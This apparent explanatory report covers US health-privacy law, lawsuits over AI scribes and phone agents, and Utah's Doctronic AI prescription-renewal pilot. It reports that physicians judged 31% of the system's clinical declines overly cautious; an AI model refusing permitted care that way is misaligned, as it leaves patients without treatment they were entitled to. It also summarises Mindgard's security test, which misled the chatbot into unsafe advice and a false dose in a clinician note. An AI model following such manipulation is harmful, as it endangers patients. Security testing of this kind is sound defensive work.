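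If the tool's maker had no business associate contract with Hopkins, the Privacy Rule would not normally permit the upload, even if nobody at that company looked at the data. Uploading the data to the same model might have been lawful through a product covered by such a contract. An employee who pastes in a spreadsheet may see no difference between the two products, so a clinic that bans consumer chatbots should also give staff an approved alternative. Credit monitoring helps against identity theft, but it doesn't remove a diagnosis from another company's servers.

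### What changed in November 2026

HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026. They take effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The changes began as a proposal that HHS published in January 2021 (HHS, *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*). The final rule came almost six years after HHS first announced the proposal (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*).

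Clinics have 180 days after the effective date to comply. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, gives the compliance date as July 19, 2027. Some existing vendor contracts have more time, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

The main changes for patients are:

- **Speed.** A clinic must supply records within 15 calendar days of a request, down from 30. It can take one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing.
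- **Cost.** Patients pay nothing to view or download electronic records through a portal, an app or a certified data connection.
- **Apps.** Patients can have their records sent to a personal health app if the clinic is able to produce them in that form.
- **Identity checks.** A clinic may not use a check that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable.
- **Social care.** A clinic may share information with social services agencies and community organisations to coordinate an individual's care, without the patient's authorisation.

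State laws with shorter deadlines or stricter privacy rules still apply, as Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform's *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices' records access requirements* (2026) points out.

The 15-day limit will also apply to an agent's transcripts if they are part of the designated record set. The rule on identity checks will be hard for phone agents to follow, because asking for too much proof could obstruct a patient's access and asking for too little could send her chart to an impostor.

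Under the social care provision, if the woman mentions in passing that she is about to lose her apartment, the agent might flag the remark and the clinic might contact a housing agency. She might be grateful, or she might object because she assumed that only a nurse would read the message.

The new HIPAA rule on personal health apps may also benefit patients' own AI agents. According to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026), the rule distinguishes apps that work primarily for the patient from products that act for a health care organisation. One company can sell both, so a clinic needs to know whom the software works for before it sends a chart.

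### After the record reaches an app

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information. Johnson (2026) explains in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* that if a patient has her chart sent to an app that doesn't work for a covered entity, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but not the app's. The app's maker could use her blood-pressure history for advertising or model training, subject to its privacy policy and other laws. Free and faster transfers will probably create many more copies that HIPAA doesn't protect.

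Jennifer Oliva, in an article republished by Techdirt in September 2026, describes HIPAA as narrower than its reputation. For example, it doesn't cover period trackers, wearable devices or internet searches about a diagnosis, which many patients may not expect.

In 2026, a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 for the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would direct HHS to write HIPAA-like rules for health apps and wearables. The bill would also require clinics to warn patients who request their records that HIPAA does not protect those records once they leave the clinic. Johnson is unsure whether the bill will pass, and thinks the rules could take years even if it does. Clinics could add the warning now at almost no cost.

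### The FTC and state laws

App companies must follow several rules besides their own privacy policies, although Johnson writes that they break the law only if they depart from those policies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule against companies outside HIPAA. The rule covers apps that can draw health information from several sources, such as a patient's typing and a fitness tracker. Their companies must tell users, the FTC and sometimes the media about a breach.

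The FTC's *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) explains that, under the Health Breach Notification Rule, an app commits a breach if it discloses sensitive health information without the user's authorisation, even if no hacker was involved. The FTC first enforced the rule in February 2023, when GoodRx, a drug discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million over allegations that it had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and other companies. The maker of Premom, a fertility app, agreed to a $100,000 penalty later that year. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to clarify its coverage of health apps.

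The rule would very probably cover an app whose agent imports the woman's chart and discusses it with her. If hostile text made that agent reveal the chart, the company would probably have to notify her. It is less clear whether the rule covers a general chatbot if she pastes a single message into it.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires a company to get consent before collecting health data beyond what it needs to provide the service a person asked for. Selling health data requires a separate signed authorisation. People can demand that a company delete their data, and they can sue over violations. The act exempts protected health information under HIPAA, so it would apply mainly after the woman's record had left the clinic.

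California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act applies to clinics and their contractors, and it treats many businesses that offer health-record or medical apps as health care providers. Patients can claim $1,000 each for a negligent release without proving any loss. If a leak affected 3,182 Californians, the number in the Johns Hopkins notice, the theoretical total would be about $3.2 million. But California courts have limited such claims by requiring evidence that someone actually viewed the information, which may be hard to find when only software has processed it. A later section covers patients' lawsuits over recorded conversations.

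### How the GDPR differs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers health data in both clinics and apps, so a patient's record stays protected when it moves between them. Organisations may process health data only on grounds listed in the regulation. A clinic can usually rely on needing the data to provide care under a duty of professional secrecy, while a consumer app normally needs explicit consent.

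Under the GDPR, the clinic is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the agent's vendor is its "processor", which must follow the clinic's documented instructions. The vendor needs the clinic's authorisation to bring in a model provider. If that authorisation is general, the vendor must tell the clinic about any change of provider and let it object. HIPAA gives clinics no such right. A vendor that chose to train its own product on the messages would become a controller for that purpose and would need its own legal basis.

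A clinic must also complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk, which includes using health data on a large scale. The assessment must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, how it could harm patients, and how the clinic will prevent that harm. A hospital with a messaging agent would almost certainly need an assessment, but a doctor working alone might not.

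Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such decisions use health data, they generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An agent that decides alone that a patient with swollen ankles can wait three weeks may be making such a decision. This may still be true if a nurse reviews the agent's ratings but nearly always accepts them. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an urgency score.

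The GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches is much shorter than HIPAA's. A clinic generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised alteration, so a false diagnosis inserted into a chart by an attacker would count even if nobody had read the chart.

Governments are loosening some of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the definition of personal data, the rule on automated decisions and the 72-hour deadline. Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, relaxed its limits on automated decisions in a 2025 act but kept stricter limits for decisions that use health data.

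### Does HIPAA suit AI vendors?

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 mainly to keep insurance portable between jobs, standardise electronic billing and fight fraud (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining HIPAA*). HIPAA's contractor rules suit a billing company that processes a claim and has no further use for it. An AI vendor has a much stronger reason to keep patients' messages, because it can gain lasting value from every one it reads.

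When HHS asked how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, EPIC answered that HHS should concentrate on protecting patients instead. EPIC objects that training AI requires large amounts of patient data and gives more organisations access to it, which increases the risk of exposure and attracts hackers. It wants developers to obtain separate, explicit consent before they train on a patient's data, even if the data has been de-identified. It also wants limits on how much patient data any health-related AI system uses, and a review of whether current de-identification methods are adequate.

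The case for easier sharing is that patients suffer when information doesn't reach the people treating them. According to GAO, HHS said the old privacy standards might discourage care coordination. Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that Paula Stannard, director of HHS's Office for Civil Rights, said she was "convinced" the new rule would improve data sharing. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well, told a conference that she navigates more than 40 portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. She also blamed an incident in her daughter's care on systems failing to share a known contraindication. Valdes has a commercial interest in data sharing, but many families of seriously ill patients would recognise the problem.

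Using old messages may also improve safety. The Stanford checker described earlier found twice as many errors in draft replies when researchers showed it how clinicians had answered similar messages. If clinics needed every patient's consent to use messages this way, they would have fewer examples, and patients who rarely answer forms might be missing from them.

But that argument is much stronger for a clinic that uses messages to test and correct its own agent than for a vendor that uses them to build products for other customers. EPIC's demand for consent therefore seems most persuasive when vendors train on messages. Europe is trying a different compromise with its European Health Data Space. From 2029, companies will be able to apply for permits to train algorithms on most kinds of health data inside secure systems, and patients will be able to opt out.

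## What have patients sued over when AI recorded or processed their conversations?

Most of the lawsuits so far concern ambient scribes that recorded patients' appointments. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, which only government bodies enforce, so they rely on wiretap and medical confidentiality laws. Some of these laws let patients claim a fixed sum for each violation without proving that it harmed them.

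A complaint against two California health systems, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), relies on three such laws:

- **The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)** forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. A patient can claim $5,000 per violation, or three times her actual loss if that is greater.
- **California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act**, described earlier, allows claims of $1,000.
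- **The federal Wiretap Act** restricts the interception of conversations and allows claims of up to $10,000. It generally permits interception if one participant consents.

These sums add up quickly. If a clinic recorded 10,000 visits without valid consent, the theoretical total under CIPA would be:

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

Settlements can pay far less per person. Kumar and Cornacchio (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describe a suit against Kaiser over website trackers, which can send details of what patients do online to companies such as Google. Kaiser's settlement fund of up to $47.5 million covered about 13.4 million members, which comes to at most $3.54 each.

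### Is the vendor a tool or a third party?

Much of the legal argument is about whether the vendor is the clinic's tool, like a tape recorder, or a third party listening in. The distinction matters under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) because a clinic can't eavesdrop on its own conversation with a patient, but an outside company can.

California's federal trial courts have used two approaches to decide whether a vendor is a third party to a conversation. Under the "extension" approach, a vendor that only processes conversations for its customer is treated as part of that customer's equipment. Under the "capability" approach, a vendor is a third party if it could use the conversations for its own purposes, even if it never does.

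The best-known ruling on AI is *Ambriz v. Google*, from the Northern District of California. Callers to companies such as Verizon and Home Depot alleged that Google's customer service software had transcribed and analysed their calls without their knowledge. The court dismissed an earlier version of the complaint but let the case proceed on February 10, 2025. The court followed *Javier v. Assurance IQ* in adopting the capability approach, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

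On a motion to dismiss, the judge had to accept the callers' allegations as true (Top Class Actions, 2025), and the court did not find that Google had misused anyone's call. Under the ruling, capability alone may be enough for a claim to survive such a motion, which gives a company a strong reason to settle.

The capability approach helps patients because they can't see what a vendor does with their recordings. But almost any company that processes speech on its own servers could learn from it, so the test could make most cloud vendors third parties. A health care vendor can point to its HIPAA contract, which limits how it may use patients' words. That should help the vendor, but a judge who reads "capability" literally might consider what its systems can do rather than what its contract allows.

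### The suits over recorded visits

The table lists the main health care cases, including two about phone calls.

| Defendant | Court | Main allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | San Diego County Superior Court, November 2025 | A scribe recorded a visit without the patient's consent | No ruling on the main arguments by late July 2026 |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | US District Court, Northern District of California, April 2026 | Scribes recorded visits and sent them to a vendor without consent | No ruling on the main arguments by late July 2026 |
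| Dayton Children's Hospital | A US district court, reported in November 2026 | A vendor used recordings of children's visits to improve its products | Recent; the hospital disputes the allegations |
| Heartland Dental and RingCentral | US District Court, Northern District of Illinois, July 2025 | AI listened to patients' phone calls | Dismissed for good in July 2026 |
| A hospice provider | A federal court in California | AI software recorded clients' phone calls | Motion to dismiss failed in January 2025 |

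The first three cases all involve Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe. In the Sharp case, patient Jose Saucedo says he learned from reading his notes that the scribe had recorded his July 2025 appointment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He also alleges that Sharp's record system inserted standard wording into charts, falsely stating that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. If he can prove this, Sharp could also have trouble showing that its other patients consented, because a hospital would normally rely on those chart entries as evidence. Sharp called patient safety and privacy its "top priorities" but declined to discuss the case, ArcaMax reported.

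Kumar and Cornacchio also describe Saucedo's claim that Sharp could not make the vendor delete a recording after a patient objected. Whether a provider can have a recording or an agent's transcript deleted depends on its contract with the vendor.

The three plaintiffs in the Sutter and MemorialCare case make similar allegations and propose a nationwide class of patients. They say the health systems had no standard script for obtaining consent and no reliable light or sound to show that the scribe was on. Abridge offers clinicians a script, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, so the dispute may partly concern whether clinicians used it. If only some did, the health systems could argue that the patients' experiences differ too much for one class action.

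The plaintiffs also allege "upon information and belief" that Abridge may have used recordings to improve its models, which means they suspect this but do not claim to know it first-hand. The allegation matters because a vendor that trains on recordings looks more like a third party.

The Dayton case centers on the alleged use of patient recordings to train AI. Van Alstin reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the parent who sued has two children who received care at the hospital, including mental health care. The parent claims that nobody mentioned the scribe. The suit also alleges that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents for Abridge to use the recordings, and in some cases did not tell them the recordings would be used to train AI. The hospital says it strongly disputes the allegations. Van Alstin writes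 that the case has class-action status, but it is more likely a proposed class action, because courts rarely grant that status so early.

Ohio, unlike California, generally lets one participant consent to a recording, so the hospital could argue that its clinicians' consent was enough. Pennsylvania requires everyone's consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in November on a class action filed in Pittsburgh alleging that health care providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretap law.

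Patients may also struggle to obtain the recordings. A judge in Washington State ruled that patients have no right to them and compared exam-room audio to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

### The dental patient whose calls AI analysed

The Heartland case is closer to patient messaging because it concerns phone calls, and it has produced the fullest ruling. Heartland provides administrative services to more than 1,700 dental practices. It bought a RingCentral phone system whose AI transcribes and summarises calls and analyses the caller's tone. The system also flags missed chances to book an appointment so staff can call the patient back. Megan Lisota, who had called her dental clinic several times about appointments, sued both companies under the federal Wiretap Act.

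Lindsay Jenkins, a federal judge in northern Illinois, first dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* on January 13, 2026. The Wiretap Act does not treat a communications provider's listening "in the ordinary course of its business" as interception. Some courts apply this exception to anything that serves a legitimate business purpose, while others require a link between the listening and the service itself.

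Jenkins found that RingCentral qualified even under the narrower test because it sold an AI-powered phone service that could not work without listening to calls in real time. She considered training the company's algorithms on those calls at least incidental to the service. She distinguished the case from earlier ones in which Google and Facebook allegedly scanned messages to target advertising.

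Lisota filed a new complaint in February. She now described the AI tools as a separate, optional product and added a claim for intrusion on her privacy, according to JD Supra's *When AI Answers the Phone*. Jenkins dismissed the complaint on July 24, this time with prejudice, so Lisota cannot file it again in that court. She had argued that the companies' reading of the exception would leave it without a limit. Jenkins replied that the facts "fall well within the one that plainly exists", Busch reported in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

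Lisota's objection is somewhat persuasive, because if a vendor's advertising defines its ordinary business, the vendor can bring more listening within the exception by selling it as a feature. The ruling still leaves targeted advertising outside the exception, but it gives vendors considerable freedom to train on patients' calls.

The decision also has limited reach. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that Lisota brought no claim under a state law such as CIPA. In the hospice case, a California federal judge let the CIPA claim proceed after a client alleged that the provider had used AI to record phone calls without consent, according to Law360's *Hospice Provider Can’t Dodge Wiretapping, Privacy Lawsuit* (2025). A vendor's use of calls to train its models may therefore count against it under CIPA even if it makes little difference under federal law.

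### Did the patient consent, and was she harmed?

Consent is the simplest defence, but it covers only what the patient agreed to. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which a customer who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice did not disclose that another company's AI would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. If courts agree, many clinics' existing phone notices will be inadequate.

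Under federal law, the clinic's own consent is usually enough to make recording a conversation legal. That consent is no defence if the conversation was intercepted in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Plaintiffs in a case against Granola, a meeting notetaker, argue that violating the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is such a wrong. Patients could try the same argument with medical confidentiality laws. If courts accepted it, patients could use a stricter state law to defeat the federal consent defence, and clinics would face a much greater risk of liability under the federal act.

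Defendants have had mixed results arguing that nobody was injured. Federal courts hear only cases about concrete harm. In July 2026, one dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit over AI features in Gmail and other products, because the users had not identified any personal information that the AI accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Health Defeats Patients' Suit Over Google Data Sharing* (2026) reported that Oracle Health won on similar grounds in April, although that case concerned website tracking, not AI.

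But Heartland lost this argument, even though it won the case. Jenkins decided that secretly listening to phone calls is similar enough to a long-recognised invasion of privacy to count as harm. State courts can be less strict about injury, which Bleicher and Landis think is probably why the Chipotle customer brought only state claims.

### When the agent itself answers

An agent that answers the phone takes part in the conversation, so patients can't object to it on quite the same grounds as a scribe that only listens to an exam. Jenkins's ruling defines a party under the federal act as someone who takes part in the conversation, even if the caller meant to reach someone else. If Heartland's own call centre had answered Lisota, it would have been a party and could have consented to RingCentral's listening. By the same reasoning, a clinic whose agent answers its calls should normally be able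 to consent under the act.

It is less clear whether the agent's vendor is also a party to the conversation. Jenkins noted that courts are split on whether a technology company that carries or processes a conversation is a party to it, and she did not decide the question. Her ruling also did not address software that talks, because RingCentral's software only listened.

The closest ruling on software that talks to callers comes from a pizza-ordering case, *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. A customer phoned Domino's and gave her name, address and card details to an AI that she took for an employee. On August 11, 2025, the Northern District of California let her CIPA claims proceed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Judge Susan Illston used the capability approach, so the vendor could be a third party even though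 its software took the order. *Ambriz* supports the same conclusion, since Google's product can also talk to callers as a virtual agent.

These are early rulings by trial courts, and neither case involved a clinic. None of the rulings described here decides whether the vendor of a clinic's agent is a party to the patient's call. They do suggest which arguments from the scribe cases would carry over:

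- **Use by the vendor.** This argument applies with nearly full force in California, because the vendor can learn from a call whether its software speaks or only listens.
- **Recording without consent.** CIPA requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, so being a party does not entitle the clinic to record it. The argument is weaker for a chat, because a patient who types a message knows that the system will keep a written copy.
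- **A hidden listener.** This argument weakens if the agent says that it is software. It remains strong if the patient believes she is talking to a receptionist.

The ordinary-business defence may not be available to every vendor either. It covers providers of communication services, and Lisota did not dispute that RingCentral was one. A company that supplies only the agent, while another company runs the phone line, might not qualify.

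A clinic in California could follow AB 3030, the state's AI disclosure law, and still face a recording claim, because the law does not require the clinic to mention recording or the vendor's use of the call. A safer greeting would mention both and let patients choose to speak with a person before describing their symptoms. Transferring a patient to a nurse would solve the problem only if the recording also stopped.

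## What happened when Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions?

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system authorise prescription renewals. Doctronic, the company that runs the system, began by having a physician approve every renewal, and was still doing so about seven months later. The results so far therefore show how often the system and Doctronic's physicians agreed, but not how safe the system would be without them.

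Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company to gather evidence on whether the rule should change, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for this pilot. Despite the title, the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025.

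### How a renewal works

Doctronic already offered a free, anonymous health chatbot and video visits with physicians for $39. The renewal service has more checks. This is the process in the agreement, with some details from Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026):

1. The patient confirms that she is in Utah, creates an account and proves her identity with a selfie and a photo ID.
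2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name to her identity and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician.
4. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had.
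5. The system either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Each renewal costs $4, and the patient gets a free video visit if the system does not approve her request, according to Medical Economics (2026).

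If the woman with swollen ankles lived in Utah, she could use this service, because amlodipine is on its drug list. The system should ask her about side effects, so it is more likely to learn about the swelling than an agent that only processes the refill request. But it might have no recent blood pressure readings or kidney test results. If she said nothing had changed, it would probably approve the renewal.

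Her regular doctor might not hear about it either. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. Doctronic does send its renewals to Surescripts, where doctors could find them if their record systems are connected.

### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

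- **Phase 1:** a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase 2:** for the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase 3:** physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase.

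The original threshold of 250 patients was also low for so many drugs. The list had about 190, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, birth control pills, diabetes drugs and blood thinners, so the average was fewer than two patients per drug. In theory, blood thinners could have moved to phase 2 based on patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets. The state later fixed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move.

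Phase 3 would be weak at finding rare errors. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals in a month and four of them are dangerous. The chance that a random sample misses all four is:

0.90⁴ ≈ 66% with a 10% sample

0.95⁴ ≈ 81% with a 5% sample

A sample can still show that the system is getting worse overall, and the agreement adds automated checks of every conversation. Those checks use another language model, which may have the same weaknesses as the first.

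### What the state waived and what it kept

Utah agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's system authorises a renewal under the agreement. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to make medical records available to patients.

A second waiver protects the physician whose name is on the prescription. The Division of Professional Licensing will not take action against a Doctronic provider for relying on the system "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as that provider does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. Without this waiver, a physician named on thousands of renewals they had never read could risk their licence.

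The state's public explanation is hard to reconcile with that waiver. In its FAQ, the office tells patients that a licensed physician is responsible for every prescription and that the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched". The standards still exist, but the state has promised not to enforce some of them in Doctronic's case. Patients can still sue, so the physician still has some responsibility.

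The agreement leaves privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws in force, along with federal law and the legal remedies of anyone the system harms. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI and how it will use their information. It may not sell their data or use it for advertising, even after removing names. It must also report to the state any complaints and any harm from a renewal that it learns about, though it may never learn that a patient went to hospital. A clinic that uses an ordinary messaging agent often has no such reporting duty.

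### Mindgard's security test

In March 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that it had misled Doctronic's public chatbot into giving unsafe medical advice and putting a false dose into a note meant for a clinician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It acknowledged potential weaknesses under hostile use but concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". It added that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

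Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the renewal service, so its test did not involve most of the pilot's safeguards. Unlike the public chatbot, the renewal service requires an identity check and a photo of a label. It also compares the dose with pharmacy records, limits which drugs it can renew and, in phase 1, requires a physician's approval. If a patient typed a false dose, the mismatch with the pharmacy record should therefore send the case to a physician.

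The test is more relevant to the interview. Doctronic's proposal describes using its existing health assistant for renewals, so the two services may share weaknesses. Pharmacy records cannot confirm that a patient has no new symptoms. If a misleading conversation produced a false summary, the reviewing physician could approve the renewal based on it. Lying to a human doctor would have much the same result, although the doctor might notice hesitation or ask for a blood test.

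The state's answer about typical users does not address people who try to mislead the system. Axios reported critics' fears that patients with addictions could manipulate it into renewing prescriptions a doctor would refuse to renew. Excluding controlled substances removes most of the motive, but the original list of renewable drugs included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The state has since removed that medicine from the list.

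### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had started. In an April 20 letter, the board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical decision, because doses may need adjusting and side effects or new drug interactions may have appeared. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

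The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. They also pointed out that the board is advisory and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

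That answered the demand for immediate suspension well, since phase 1 resembles an ordinary telehealth service in which software prepares the paperwork. It was less convincing on the board's main objection, which was about what would happen once physicians no longer approved renewals beforehand.

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave a more specific example in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, objected that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing laws, attributed the opposition mainly to doctors' economic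 fears. Doctors do have a financial interest, but that does not rebut Smith's point about ulcers.

Because of the dispute, the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new pilots before they are approved.

### Should the system have to see the patient's full record?

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew a drug without seeing the patient's chart. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not test results, blood pressure or a note recording a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

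The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, describes three options. The state could require access to the patient's record, or a video visit with a physician if the record was unavailable. It could encourage patients to do either but let them decline both, or it could change nothing. The office recommended encouraging patients. On the patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to recommend sharing the record or booking a free video visit, and note the reason if the patient declined.

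The memorandum gives three main arguments for not requiring access:

- **Other renewals rely on limited information too.** Telehealth doctors often prescribe without a patient's earlier records, and busy clinics approve many refills with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's permission.
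- **A requirement would exclude people who need the service.** One estimate puts the share of Utah adults without a primary care provider at 22.1%.
- **The riskiest drugs were already off the list.** The office therefore expected little extra safety from compulsory access.

The memorandum identifies a gap in the first argument. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, but a chatbot can do neither. The memorandum also concedes that records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot does. An emergency refill normally covers a short delay, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days.

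The third argument is the least convincing. The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant, and chlorthalidone, for which it requires a blood test.

The case for access is stronger. The memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Many of those deaths are unrelated to expired prescriptions, but a patient who runs out of a blood pressure drug because she can't get an appointment faces a real risk. Requiring patients to provide a record or have a free video visit would still have let most of them renew. It would mainly have burdened those unwilling or unable to do either, and the memorandum does not estimate how many there are.

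### Tighter rules for some drugs

The same memorandum proposed new conditions for drugs that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

| Drugs | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeats | Remove them from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, warning signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill; escalate if any answer is yes. Start with a 30-day supply, require current laboratory results, and require a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that |
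| Steroids such as prednisone | Never renew short courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These conditions address much of Smith's criticism about blood thinners, because a bleeding ulcer may cause symptoms that the questions would reveal. An ulcer without symptoms could still go unnoticed until the day-90 visit. The state has confirmed that it removed flecainide and butalbital.

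### Doctronic's terms of service

The AI office also found that Doctronic's published terms conflicted with its role in the pilot. In the terms, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor-patient relationship, and excluded liability for harm from delayed care. It also limited damages on any claim to the greater of $200 or six months of the patient's fees.

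At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months before her fees exceeded $200. A patient who renewed three drugs every month would pay $72 over those six months, so the liability limit would be $200, even if a wrong renewal had put her in hospital.

The office concluded that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company delete the malpractice disclaimer, stop denying a doctor-patient relationship for AI renewals, and lift the damages cap for claims about renewals in the pilot. Courts might have refused to enforce some of the original terms, but a patient who reads that she cannot sue may never ask a lawyer.

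It is unclear how fully Doctronic has complied. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, lists updated terms to clarify liability as one of the improvements to the pilot. The AI office's FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, but its list of changes to Doctronic's contract includes only the two removed drugs and the new threshold for phase 2.

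The original agreement preserved patients' legal remedies but did not stop Doctronic from asking patients to waive them in its own terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) closed this gap for Nolla Health, a later participant. It forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm in any user terms and requires Nolla to submit those terms before launch.

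### What the first results show

In January, just after the pilot started, a state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The figure appears to come from a study that Doctronic's staff conducted and the company attached to its application. The study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care telehealth visits. Their treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81%. Urgent care visits are a poor test of renewals, where the hard part is noticing that a long-term drug no longer suits the patient. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the pilot began.

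Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state published the first such data in May, covering five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. When the system declined on clinical grounds, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and thought it overly cautious in the other 31%.

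The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests and assumes that the last two cover every request the system declined.

| The system's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Do not renew | Agreed | 193 |
| Do not renew | Overly cautious | 87 |

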